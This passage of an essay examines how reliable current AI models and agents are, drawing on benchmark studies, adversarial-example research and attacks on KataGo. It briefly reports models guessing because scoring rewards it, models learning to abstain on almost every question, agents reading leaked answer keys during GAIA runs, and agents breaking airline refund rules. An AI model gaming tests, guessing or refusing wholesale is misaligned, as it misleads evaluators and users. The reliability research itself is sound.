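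Developers can also change the reward during training. *TruthRL* (2025) rewards an abstention more than a wrong answer and less than a right one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for abstaining trades accuracy against hallucination fairly directly. But *KARL* (2026) describes models that learn early on to abstain on nearly every question and then stop learning.

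Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the whole account in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a transformer must always produce a next word and has no way to detect what it doesn't know, so only an outside checker can stop it from making things up. But a model that must produce words can still produce "I don't know". GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions in the ordinary test and only 1.5% when the instructions gave no credit for declining, so incentives clearly affect how often it abstains. Their case for outside checkers is stronger, at least where someone has a trustworthy store of facts to check against. Abstaining makes a system safer, but it makes the system more reliable only for users who accept "I don't know" as a result.

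### Shortcuts

A network can also fail on an unfamiliar input because it learned the wrong rule from familiar ones. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. They demonstrated one with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, it did no better than chance, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than shape.

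The network could have classified those training pictures by at least three features, namely shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An ordinary test can't show which one the network uses because it repeats the same coincidences. The researchers could find out only by using pictures in which shape and position were no longer linked.

Real datasets contain the same kind of coincidence. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers that failed to recognise cows on beaches. If 2% of cow photographs have no grass in them, a network that relies on grass misses at most 2% of cows, so learning a better cue would reduce its average error very little. Other classifiers relied on surface texture and labelled a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

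In a more serious medical example, a network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but much less well in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans. It combined this with how common pneumonia was there, so it could score reasonably well while learning very little about the disease.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that much larger datasets still contain plenty of shortcuts. This is plausible, because collecting more pictures doesn't change the reason cows appear on grass. But their examples come from networks built before 2020, so they don't show that a current model, trained on far more pictures, would still fail to recognize a cow on a beach. The argument applies better to coincidences that nobody has noticed yet. A network's design also affects which shortcuts it can use. A convolutional network, which applies the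 same small filters at every position in an image, could not have used the position shortcut in the star-and-moon test.

### Equal scores, different models

Shortcut learning explains why networks tend towards a particular wrong rule. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how chance also affects which rule a network learns. They trained versions of the same model that differed only in details such as the random numbers used at the start. The versions did equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe particular weaknesses, such as images from an unfamiliar type of camera. Many rules fit the training data and did well on the ordinary test, so small chance differences in training determined which one each version learned.

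Ordinary tests can miss failures on rare inputs. Suppose two models are about 99% accurate, and one input in 1,000 is of some unusual kind. One model gets all of these right and the other gets all of them wrong. If they are otherwise equal, their accuracy differs by 0.1 percentage points. On a test of 10,000 images, the random choice of images alone shifts a 99% score by about that much, so the developer can't tell which model is better and may release either.

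A training method that produced a reliable model once may therefore produce an unreliable one the next time, with the same score. The same reasoning applies to current models, which can fit the same data in many ways. Repeating the experiment on the largest models would be very expensive, because each would have to be trained from scratch many times. Stress tests cost far less to run, but developers need to know which weaknesses to look for.

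### When the mix of inputs changes

As Zhao's operational profiles imply, a distribution shift can raise a model's error rate just by making the inputs it handles badly more common. Suppose a driving system misreads 20% of foggy scenes, and one scene in 1,000 is foggy where its engineers test it. Fog then adds 0.02 percentage points to its error rate. In a coastal city where one scene in five is foggy, the same weakness adds 4 percentage points. Other shifts bring kinds of input that the training data never contained, and on those a shortcut may stop working altogether.

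*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence for optimism. It tested a wide range of image models on ordinary data and on shifted versions of it, including new variants of standard photograph collections, satellite images and wildlife pictures. Accuracy on the shifted data rose closely in step with accuracy on the ordinary data, across different network designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. If this holds generally, developers can improve performance on unfamiliar inputs by raising ordinary accuracy, as they already do, without a special method for each shift. This supports the optimists' expectation that models will become more reliable as they become more capable.

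Miller and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern, with a weaker relation for some artificial distortions of small photographs and for a set of tissue images used in medicine. Even where the relation is close, a gap in accuracy can remain. A model could improve from 90% to 95% on ordinary images and from 70% to 80% on shifted ones, as the trend predicts, and still be wrong on a fifth of the shifted ones.

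This correlation can hold even though D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal ordinary accuracy performed differently under stress. Across models that range from poor to excellent, a gap of a few points under stress between two equally accurate models hardly affects the trend. Those few points matter a great deal to someone choosing between two models that are both close to 99%. The correlation is therefore good evidence that better models cope better with changed conditions, but much weaker evidence that they will reach 99.9% or 99.99% accuracy in those conditions.

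### Adversarial examples

In image recognition, an adversarial example is a picture altered to make a network give the wrong answer. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that the alteration can be too small for a person to see, so a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda may mislabel a copy that looks identical. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, recounts the finding that the same altered picture often fools networks with different designs or training data. They took this to mean that networks with excellent test scores were not learning the concepts behind the labels.

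They also suggested that this happens because many tiny changes add up. A modest-sized colour image consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of plus or minus 0.1 and adds the results. Changing one number by 0.01 alters the total by only 0.001. But if an attacker changes every number by 0.01 and chooses the directions so that all the changes push the total the same way, it moves by about 150. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.4. This is why random noise of the same size usually does no harm, and why a network can be very accurate on natural pictures but still easy to attack.

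Simple linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, so the weakness is not peculiar to deep networks. People are not entirely immune either, as the title of *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) indicates. Researchers have spent more than a decade on attacks and defences, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats the vulnerability as a general property of such networks. It matters less for ordinary reliability than the other mechanisms do, because adversarial pictures rarely arise by accident. But it matters a great deal where someone gains from an error, as with a system that screens luggage or blocks banned images. A failure rate measured on natural pictures does not show how often such a system will fail under attack.

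### Which failures would more data fix?

More training data helps most when new inputs resemble the old ones, because more examples from the same sources steadily reduce the share of situations and facts that a model has never seen. When there are many kinds of rare cases, the gains come slowly, and each further tier of rarity may require ten times the data, but this does not imply a minimum error rate. A search tool is a better remedy than a larger training set for facts first written down after training. Kalai and colleagues note that search reduces hallucinations, though a model rewarded for guessing will still guess when the search finds nothing.

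Adding more data of the same kind does little about shortcuts. If another million cow photographs contain grass as often as before, the grass rule remains just as accurate. A few thousand pictures of cows on beaches, and of meadows without cows, would help far more, because the rule would fail on them during training. The same approach works for underspecification. Training on examples where the competing rules disagree determines which rule the network learns, which ordinary data leaves to chance. However, somebody has to suspect the problem before collecting the right pictures, and engineers usually discover a shortcut when it fails. Very large and varied datasets may include such examples by luck, which is one reason larger models could improve here without anyone having planned it.

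Guessing and deliberate attacks have the least to do with the amount of training data. Whether a model guesses depends on how developers score it, and they could change the scoring immediately. An attacker searches for inputs that still fail, so halving the number of such inputs may only make the search take longer.

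## How often do current models fail, and do they fail the same way twice?

If a benchmark runs each task only once, its results can't show whether a model always fails on the same tasks or fails at random. Rabanser and colleagues ran tasks repeatedly in their Princeton University study, the source of the four components of reliability described earlier. They published the final version in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

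### How the Princeton study worked

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA that require an agent to browse the web, open files and combine several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

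The team ran each task five times under the same conditions, with the models' randomness set to zero where the provider allowed it. To vary the conditions, it had GPT-4o rewrite every instruction in five ways that imitated hurried users, as in "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" In other runs, a program interrupted some of the agent's tool calls with timeouts and server errors, or changed the format of dates and field names. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also searched the transcripts for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check.

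The study measures repeatability with outcome consistency, which is (2p − 1)² for a task where a share p of the runs succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because the outcome was the same every time. A statistical mistake in the team's first draft gave zero to every task with mixed results, so the draft's consistency figures were too low.

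### The same task, run again

Even with the corrected formula, consistency is modest. On the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average outcome consistency on GAIA ranges from 0.58 to 0.84. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 0.60. A task run five times can only score 1, 0.36 or 0.04, so an average of 0.60 means that for about 42% to 63% of the questions, GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others. For the best score, 0.84, the share is 17% to 25%.

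Wrong answer keys don't explain the inconsistency. Accuracy was higher on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set, but consistency was not reliably higher.

Agents also varied in how they reached their answers. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which the team calls a "what but not when" pattern. GPT-5.5's use of resources such as time and money typically differed between runs of the same GAIA question by about half its average, compared with about a sixth on the airline tasks. For most models, resource use was less predictable on harder GAIA questions.

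Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. The comparison between old and new models has a flaw, though, because many newer models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Users can't turn off the randomness in these models, so the team left them on their normal settings. Some of the newer models' inconsistency may therefore come from random word choice.

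METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar mixture in software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, runs each task six times. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, was close to its limit on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

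All six runs gave the same result on about two-thirds of the tasks, compared with about 3% if every attempt had been an independent coin toss. If GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on the tasks with mixed results, then after solving a task in this range once, it would solve it again at least five times out of six, and after failing once, it would fail again just as often. So GPT-5 did mostly fail the same way twice, but a user who saw it solve a task once could not count on it to do so again.

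Six runs are also too few to detect rare failures. An agent with a 95% chance of solving a task will pass six times in a row about 74% of the time, so some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" solved may have failure rates of several per cent. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) repeated the same prompts 100 times to look for unsafe answers. In the first part of the work, about 5.5% of the answers were unsafe with randomness set to zero, and about 7.6% at a high setting. The models were older or small, so these rates are weak evidence about today's best systems, but any model needs repeated testing. If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing an unsafe answer, three runs will miss the problem 86% of the time, and a hundred runs will miss it less than 1% of the time.

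### Confidence and guessing

Inconsistency would matter less if users could tell from an agent's confidence which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and that Anthropic's Claude models were the best calibrated. They measured calibration by sorting tasks into bands by the agent's stated confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its success rate. On the airline tasks, where agents were most overconfident, the calibration score rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to 0.89 for GPT-5.5.

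Some of this improvement does not require better self-assessment, since calibration scores can rise simply because accuracy does. An agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.60 for calibration when it is right half the time, and 0.90 when it is right 80% of the time. The study nonetheless presents its metrics as independent of accuracy.

The study's other measure, discrimination, avoids this problem. It is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen task it solved than about one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. On the airline tasks, discrimination rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on GAIA got 79% of its answers right but scored only 0.57 on discrimination. Someone who could check only a fifth of that agent's answers would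 catch only slightly more errors by checking the ones it was least confident about than by choosing at random.

A model can decline to answer a factual question instead of guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience that takes the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it guessed rather than declined, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate". In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). In late October, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*).

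These rates are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, rather than of all questions. If two models each answered 60% of the questions correctly, one with a 59% hallucination rate would give wrong answers to about 24% of all the questions, and one with a 4% rate to fewer than 2%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless. Still, such large differences between leading models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because tests and training reward it. The differences also mean that a buyer who needs few false statements may do better with a model that ranks lower overall.

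### Rewording, broken tools and broken rules

Rabanser and colleagues measured sensitivity to rewording by dividing an agent's accuracy on the reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals. On GAIA, the result ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91, meaning its accuracy fell from about 63% to about 57% when users typed carelessly. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks. The team attributes this to the small number of valid actions an airline agent can choose from, so a slight misreading usually still leads to the right one. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

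Almost all the models coped well with tool failures and changed data formats. The team found it counterintuitive that agents could handle a broken tool but not a casually worded request. The test's design may partly explain this. The program was set to disrupt a fifth of tool calls, but according to the team's published outline, it then retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a better chance of success each time. Only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as failures. The high scores therefore show that agents can cope with occasional faults, which is much easier than working through a serious outage.

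The clearest improvement was in following rules. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, followed the rules in only 36% of runs, compared with 95% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, and severe violations were rare. A customer-service desk handling 1,000 such requests a day with GPT-5.5 could still expect more than 60 violations. GPT-4o identified the violations, although it is older and weaker than most of the models it judged. The team lists this as a limitation and plans to check the results against human ratings.

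### Is reliability really lagging behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. For example, accuracy on GAIA rose from 33% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 63% with GPT-5.5, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60.

The overall gain looks small partly because of how the team built its score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Claude 3 Haiku got only 17% of tasks right across the two benchmarks but scores 0.69 for overall reliability, while the highest-ranked agent scores 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the score and was already high for weak models, so it had little room to rise.

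Outcome consistency has a bigger problem, because a model gets a perfect score on a task it fails every time. The team designed it this way to separate reliability from capability, but users want consistent success. As models improve, a task often goes from never solved to sometimes solved to always solved, so its consistency score falls before it rises. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and the most accurate agent both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, although Claude 3 Haiku got 13% of the questions right and the other agent got 79%.

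The dashboard's figures for the airline tasks are detailed enough to separate consistent success from consistent failure. They match three runs per task rather than the five described in the paper. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes in 78 runs. With three runs, the accuracy and consistency scores for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 leave only a few possible ways to divide the 26 tasks:

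| Model | Released | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |

The Princeton team reports that the number of erratic tasks hardly changed. But the number of tasks solved every time rose from at most three to at least 18. For a company that needs those tasks done, reliability in the ordinary sense improved greatly.

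Both results make sense if models are most erratic on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that limit rises as they improve. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation, since they come from tasks close to that model's limit. A business that gives an agent the same work every year should then see fewer failures over time, while one that always assigns the hardest work agents can do will keep seeing erratic results even as the models improve.

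This affects how much weight to give Rabanser and colleagues' earlier point that capability makes reliability redundant only when accuracy is perfect. They expect models to stay far from perfect accuracy because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. That is a good reason to keep measuring reliability separately, but a weaker reason to doubt that models will become reliable at a fixed job.

However, three successes in a row are weak evidence of high reliability. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task passes three times in a row 73% of the time. So GPT-5.5 might solve some of its 18 or 19 tasks only 90% of the time, and the study doesn't show whether it reached 99.9% on any of them. Measuring that would take thousands of runs. METR similarly says it doesn't publish results at a 99% success rate because it would need many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the answer.

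The study also covers only two benchmarks and uses only one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and the choice of scaffold can matter a lot. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the same group found that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the group's own scaffold. After also correcting some grading errors, the group declared the benchmark solved, according to *HAL*, Princeton University's general leaderboard for agents. A better scaffold might raise reliability, accuracy or both.

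The group also had to repair its GAIA setup. Agents could find the correct answers in a file they could open and on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Before the final version, the group blocked access to both sources and fixed a fault that had made agents fail every question involving a spreadsheet.

In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, the newest from May. It had no results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or other recent models, so it couldn't show whether the trend had continued.

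### Newer models and human error

Success rates on difficult work have risen quickly since the Princeton team's last tests. *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. At the benchmark's release in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% that November, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21%.

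The success rate rose roughly sixteenfold in 13 months, but Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly 59% of the projects. The index counts anything worse than the professional's version as a failure, so some of those results may still have been useful to a client. The average doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 would succeed on the same projects if it tried them all again.

People make mistakes too, and in some work they make more than the best AI systems. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in which the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians who could use reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right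 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

By these figures, MAI-DxO is less than 90% accurate (one nine), but it made fewer than half as many errors as the physicians on both sets of cases. A hospital deciding whether to use MAI-DxO would have to compare it with the doctors available as well as with an ideal standard. The hospital would also need to know how harmful the system's and the physicians' mistakes were, which the accuracy figures don't show, and whether the system does as well with real patients.

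GAIA gives the opposite result. Its questions were chosen to be simple for people, who typically get more than 90% right, while the best agent in the Princeton study got 79%. An agent can therefore be more accurate than a professional at a difficult job but less accurate than an ordinary person at an easy one. A manager who sees an agent solve a hard problem and assumes, as they would with a new employee, that it can handle simpler ones may badly misjudge where it will fail.

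## Do current models cope with inputs unlike their training?

To find out how models handle unfamiliar inputs, researchers alter questions that models can already answer, or write problems unlike anything in the training data. Repeating the same task shows only how much chance affects the result. The best models have overcome several well-known failures on these tests from a few years ago.

### Altered school mathematics

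GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 word problems in school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, then tested 25 models on them.

Changing the names had a small effect and changing the numbers had a larger one. Scores also varied between versions, with a gap between the best and worst of more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the altered ones, though for GPT-4o the difference was negligible.

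The largest drops came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. All the models did worse on such questions, and the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell by over 65%. Some models did no better after seeing eight worked examples of the same question without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

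The variation between versions is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Ivanova and colleagues called for stricter statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), which the final version of *GSM-Symbolic* cites. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions, its best and worst scores on 50 versions would typically be about 18 points apart by luck alone. Gaps of 12 and 15 points are therefore no more than one would expect from an unreliable model that gets a fifth of such questions wrong at random but has no special weakness with altered ones.

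Luck is a less plausible explanation for 21 of 25 models scoring higher on the original questions than on the variants. But all 25 models answered the same 100 original questions, which may have been slightly easier than the average variant. The drops in score from adding irrelevant clauses are much too large to be luck.

### What a drop can mean

Even a drop in score too large to be chance can have several causes. The change may have exposed brittleness. The original questions may have leaked into the training data, making the original score too high and the altered score more accurate. Or the altered questions may be harder.

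Researchers can test for leakage by writing new questions of the same kind after the model's training ends, then altering those too. The table gives invented scores for a model that drops ten points on the altered old questions.

| Cause of the drop | Old questions | Old, altered | New questions | New, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 95% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Brittleness or harder questions | 95% | 85% | 95% | 85% |

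If the model's score drops because the original questions leaked into its training data, it does no better on new questions than on altered old ones, and altering the new questions doesn't change its score. If leakage isn't the cause, altering questions the model can't have seen also lowers its score. To separate brittleness from difficulty, researchers can give people both the original and the altered questions. If people also lose ten points, the altered questions are harder, and brittleness isn't needed to explain the model's drop.

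Mirzadeh's team had only some of these controls. It kept the new numbers close in size to the old ones, so the arithmetic stayed about as hard. The drop also varied between models, which fits leakage better than difficulty, because harder questions should affect every model of similar strength. But the team didn't compare the models with real pupils. It assumed that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would cope with changed names. A pupil might well hesitate over the small kiwis, since most numbers in a school exercise are there to be used. In another test the team added steps to the calculation, such as a second price cut and a discount on a phone call. Lower scores there are weak evidence of brittleness, because those questions are harder.

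Later studies have tightened the method. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, at five levels each, to the same 100 questions, and uses an altered question only if it passes a validity check. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break* (2026) judges problems individually instead of using averages. It counts a model's success on a problem as spurious if the model always solves the original but its accuracy falls by 25 points or more on any of several kinds of rewrite. This rule is strict, since a model with a few unlucky runs on one kind of rewrite would fail.

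These controls don't show how a model reached its answer. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) notes that the studies of irrelevant clauses found similar behaviour across models but don't locate the failure inside the network. Pattern matching, which Mirzadeh proposed, is one possible explanation. Shortcut learning is a more modest one. If nearly every number in the training problems matters, a model may learn to use every number because doing so almost always works.

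### How much of the gap has closed?

The best models of 2026 now solve altered mathematics problems nearly as accurately as the originals, even when the problems are much harder than those in earlier tests. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. All the models tested remained fairly accurate when the changes only substituted words.

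Other models did much worse when the layout changed. Two open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, lost 53% and 47% on average, and some open-weight models scored zero on certain distorted or visually encoded problems. People would probably find some of those formats harder too, but the altered problems were still solvable, since GPT-5.4 lost little. Surprisingly, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, about as much as the far smaller Nemotron-7B. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model is robust just because it is strong at mathematics or comes from a leading company.

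*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) changed the reasoning that models had to continue, by leaving out steps or adding unnecessary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost at most one percentage point. The changes to the inputs were fairly mild, though, and neither study directly repeats the kiwi test on the newest models. Some sensitivity remains outside mathematics. In the Princeton study, for example, GPT-5.5 lost six points when the wording was careless.

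### Medical questions with the right answer removed

In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues published a similar test of medical knowledge in JAMA Network Open. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, the researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard benchmark, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that this was the only correct choice, 68 questions remained.

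Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* lists six wrong answers for DeepSeek, 18 for ChatGPT and 26 for Meta's Llama. Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, reports that performance sometimes fell by more than half. The two accounts conflict, because a model with 26 errors still gets 62% of the questions right. Scimex's figures may be the extra errors that altering the questions caused, rather than the totals.

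Besides disturbing a familiar pattern, removing the right answer made the questions require more confidence. A candidate can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by picking the most plausible option without being sure of it, but when the right answer is missing, they have to be confident enough to reject every option, including some that are nearly right. Doctors would probably lose marks on this version too, so finding out whether the models lost more would require testing doctors on both versions. The models may also have seen the original questions in training, since MedQA is a public benchmark.

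PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the six models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. All six are now several generations old, so the result is poor evidence about current systems. DeepSeek-R1, among the best of the six, is a reasoning model, as most leading models now are. MAI-DxO's 83% on very hard cases also suggests that newer systems can do more than recognise exam answers, though it doesn't show how they would respond when every option is wrong.

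### Puzzles with no familiar answer

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that memorised facts and patterns would be of little use. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to explore each game to work out how it works and what counts as winning.

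Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, put the best commercial model at 37.6% and the winner of its open competition at 24%. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The competition requires systems to run offline on limited hardware. In December its winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026), and four teams passed 85%.

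ARC-AGI-3 took even less time. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave those two models 0.43% and 0.18% in May 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. Faisal gives these scores for December:

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

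The standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other also lets it keep its earlier reasoning, and compresses the record of a long game so that it still fits in the model's context window. OpenAI had argued for these features after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. Much of the apparent inability to handle unfamiliar games was due to a loss of memory between moves.

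ARC-AGI-3 also compares models with people, which the other tests don't. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that GPT-6 Astra, with its memory features on, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, so the comparison is with the more successful players. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models.

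A score of 99.9% or 100% on these games does not mean that a model is 99.9% reliable. GPT-6 Astra's highest score was 99.9%, but it scored between 96.7% and 98.6% at other effort settings. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

The test games are not public, so the rise is unlikely to come from models having trained on them directly. But developers can train on games of the same kind, which would make the hidden ones more familiar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training a plausible reason for Opus 5's jump, and notes that independent tests suggested narrower gains. Gains from targeted training would still help users whose work resembles the games, but they would be weaker evidence that models can handle unfamiliar inputs in general.

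*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives some reason to think the ability is more general. It describes a competition entry that used an open-weight language model and did not train on the test games. The entry's agents learned each game by experimenting as they played, which is what ARC-AGI-3 was meant to measure. They tried short sequences of moves, recorded which rules they had confirmed or ruled out, and saved useful programs for later. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard.

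### A superhuman player with a blind spot

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much stronger than any human professional in normal play. In Go, a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program to find KataGo's weaknesses. The second program learned to draw KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late.

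Giving KataGo more time to search did not remove the weakness. The attack could succeed even when the program searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

KataGo's developers added positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers then added positions from the new attack, but another retrained attacker, which used a larger ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The defences did help, since the original attack had won more often against an undefended KataGo. But each defence worked best against rings like those in the new training data, and the attacker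 could find a different kind.

This is a clearer case of brittleness than the altered exam questions. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so leaked test answers can't explain its losses. Difficulty can't explain them either, because people find the ring positions easy to handle. KataGo hardly ever meets such a position against opponents who don't know the trick, and its average results remain superhuman. The latest of these attacks is from 2024, and newer versions of KataGo may resist them better.

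### New mathematics

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are the best evidence that models can succeed far from known answers, because the solution to an unsolved problem can't have been in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that if a network stays connected when any single link is cut, some collection of loops passes along each link exactly twice. Faisal also mentions that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

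Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote about the models of 2024, and their view that language models can't reason logically no longer fits the best current models. The new proofs are evidence of reasoning even though they combine known techniques, because most human proofs do too, and choosing the right combination is the hard part. Fable 5.2 also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but that is weaker evidence that it can handle new problems, because it was translating a proof that mathematicians already had.

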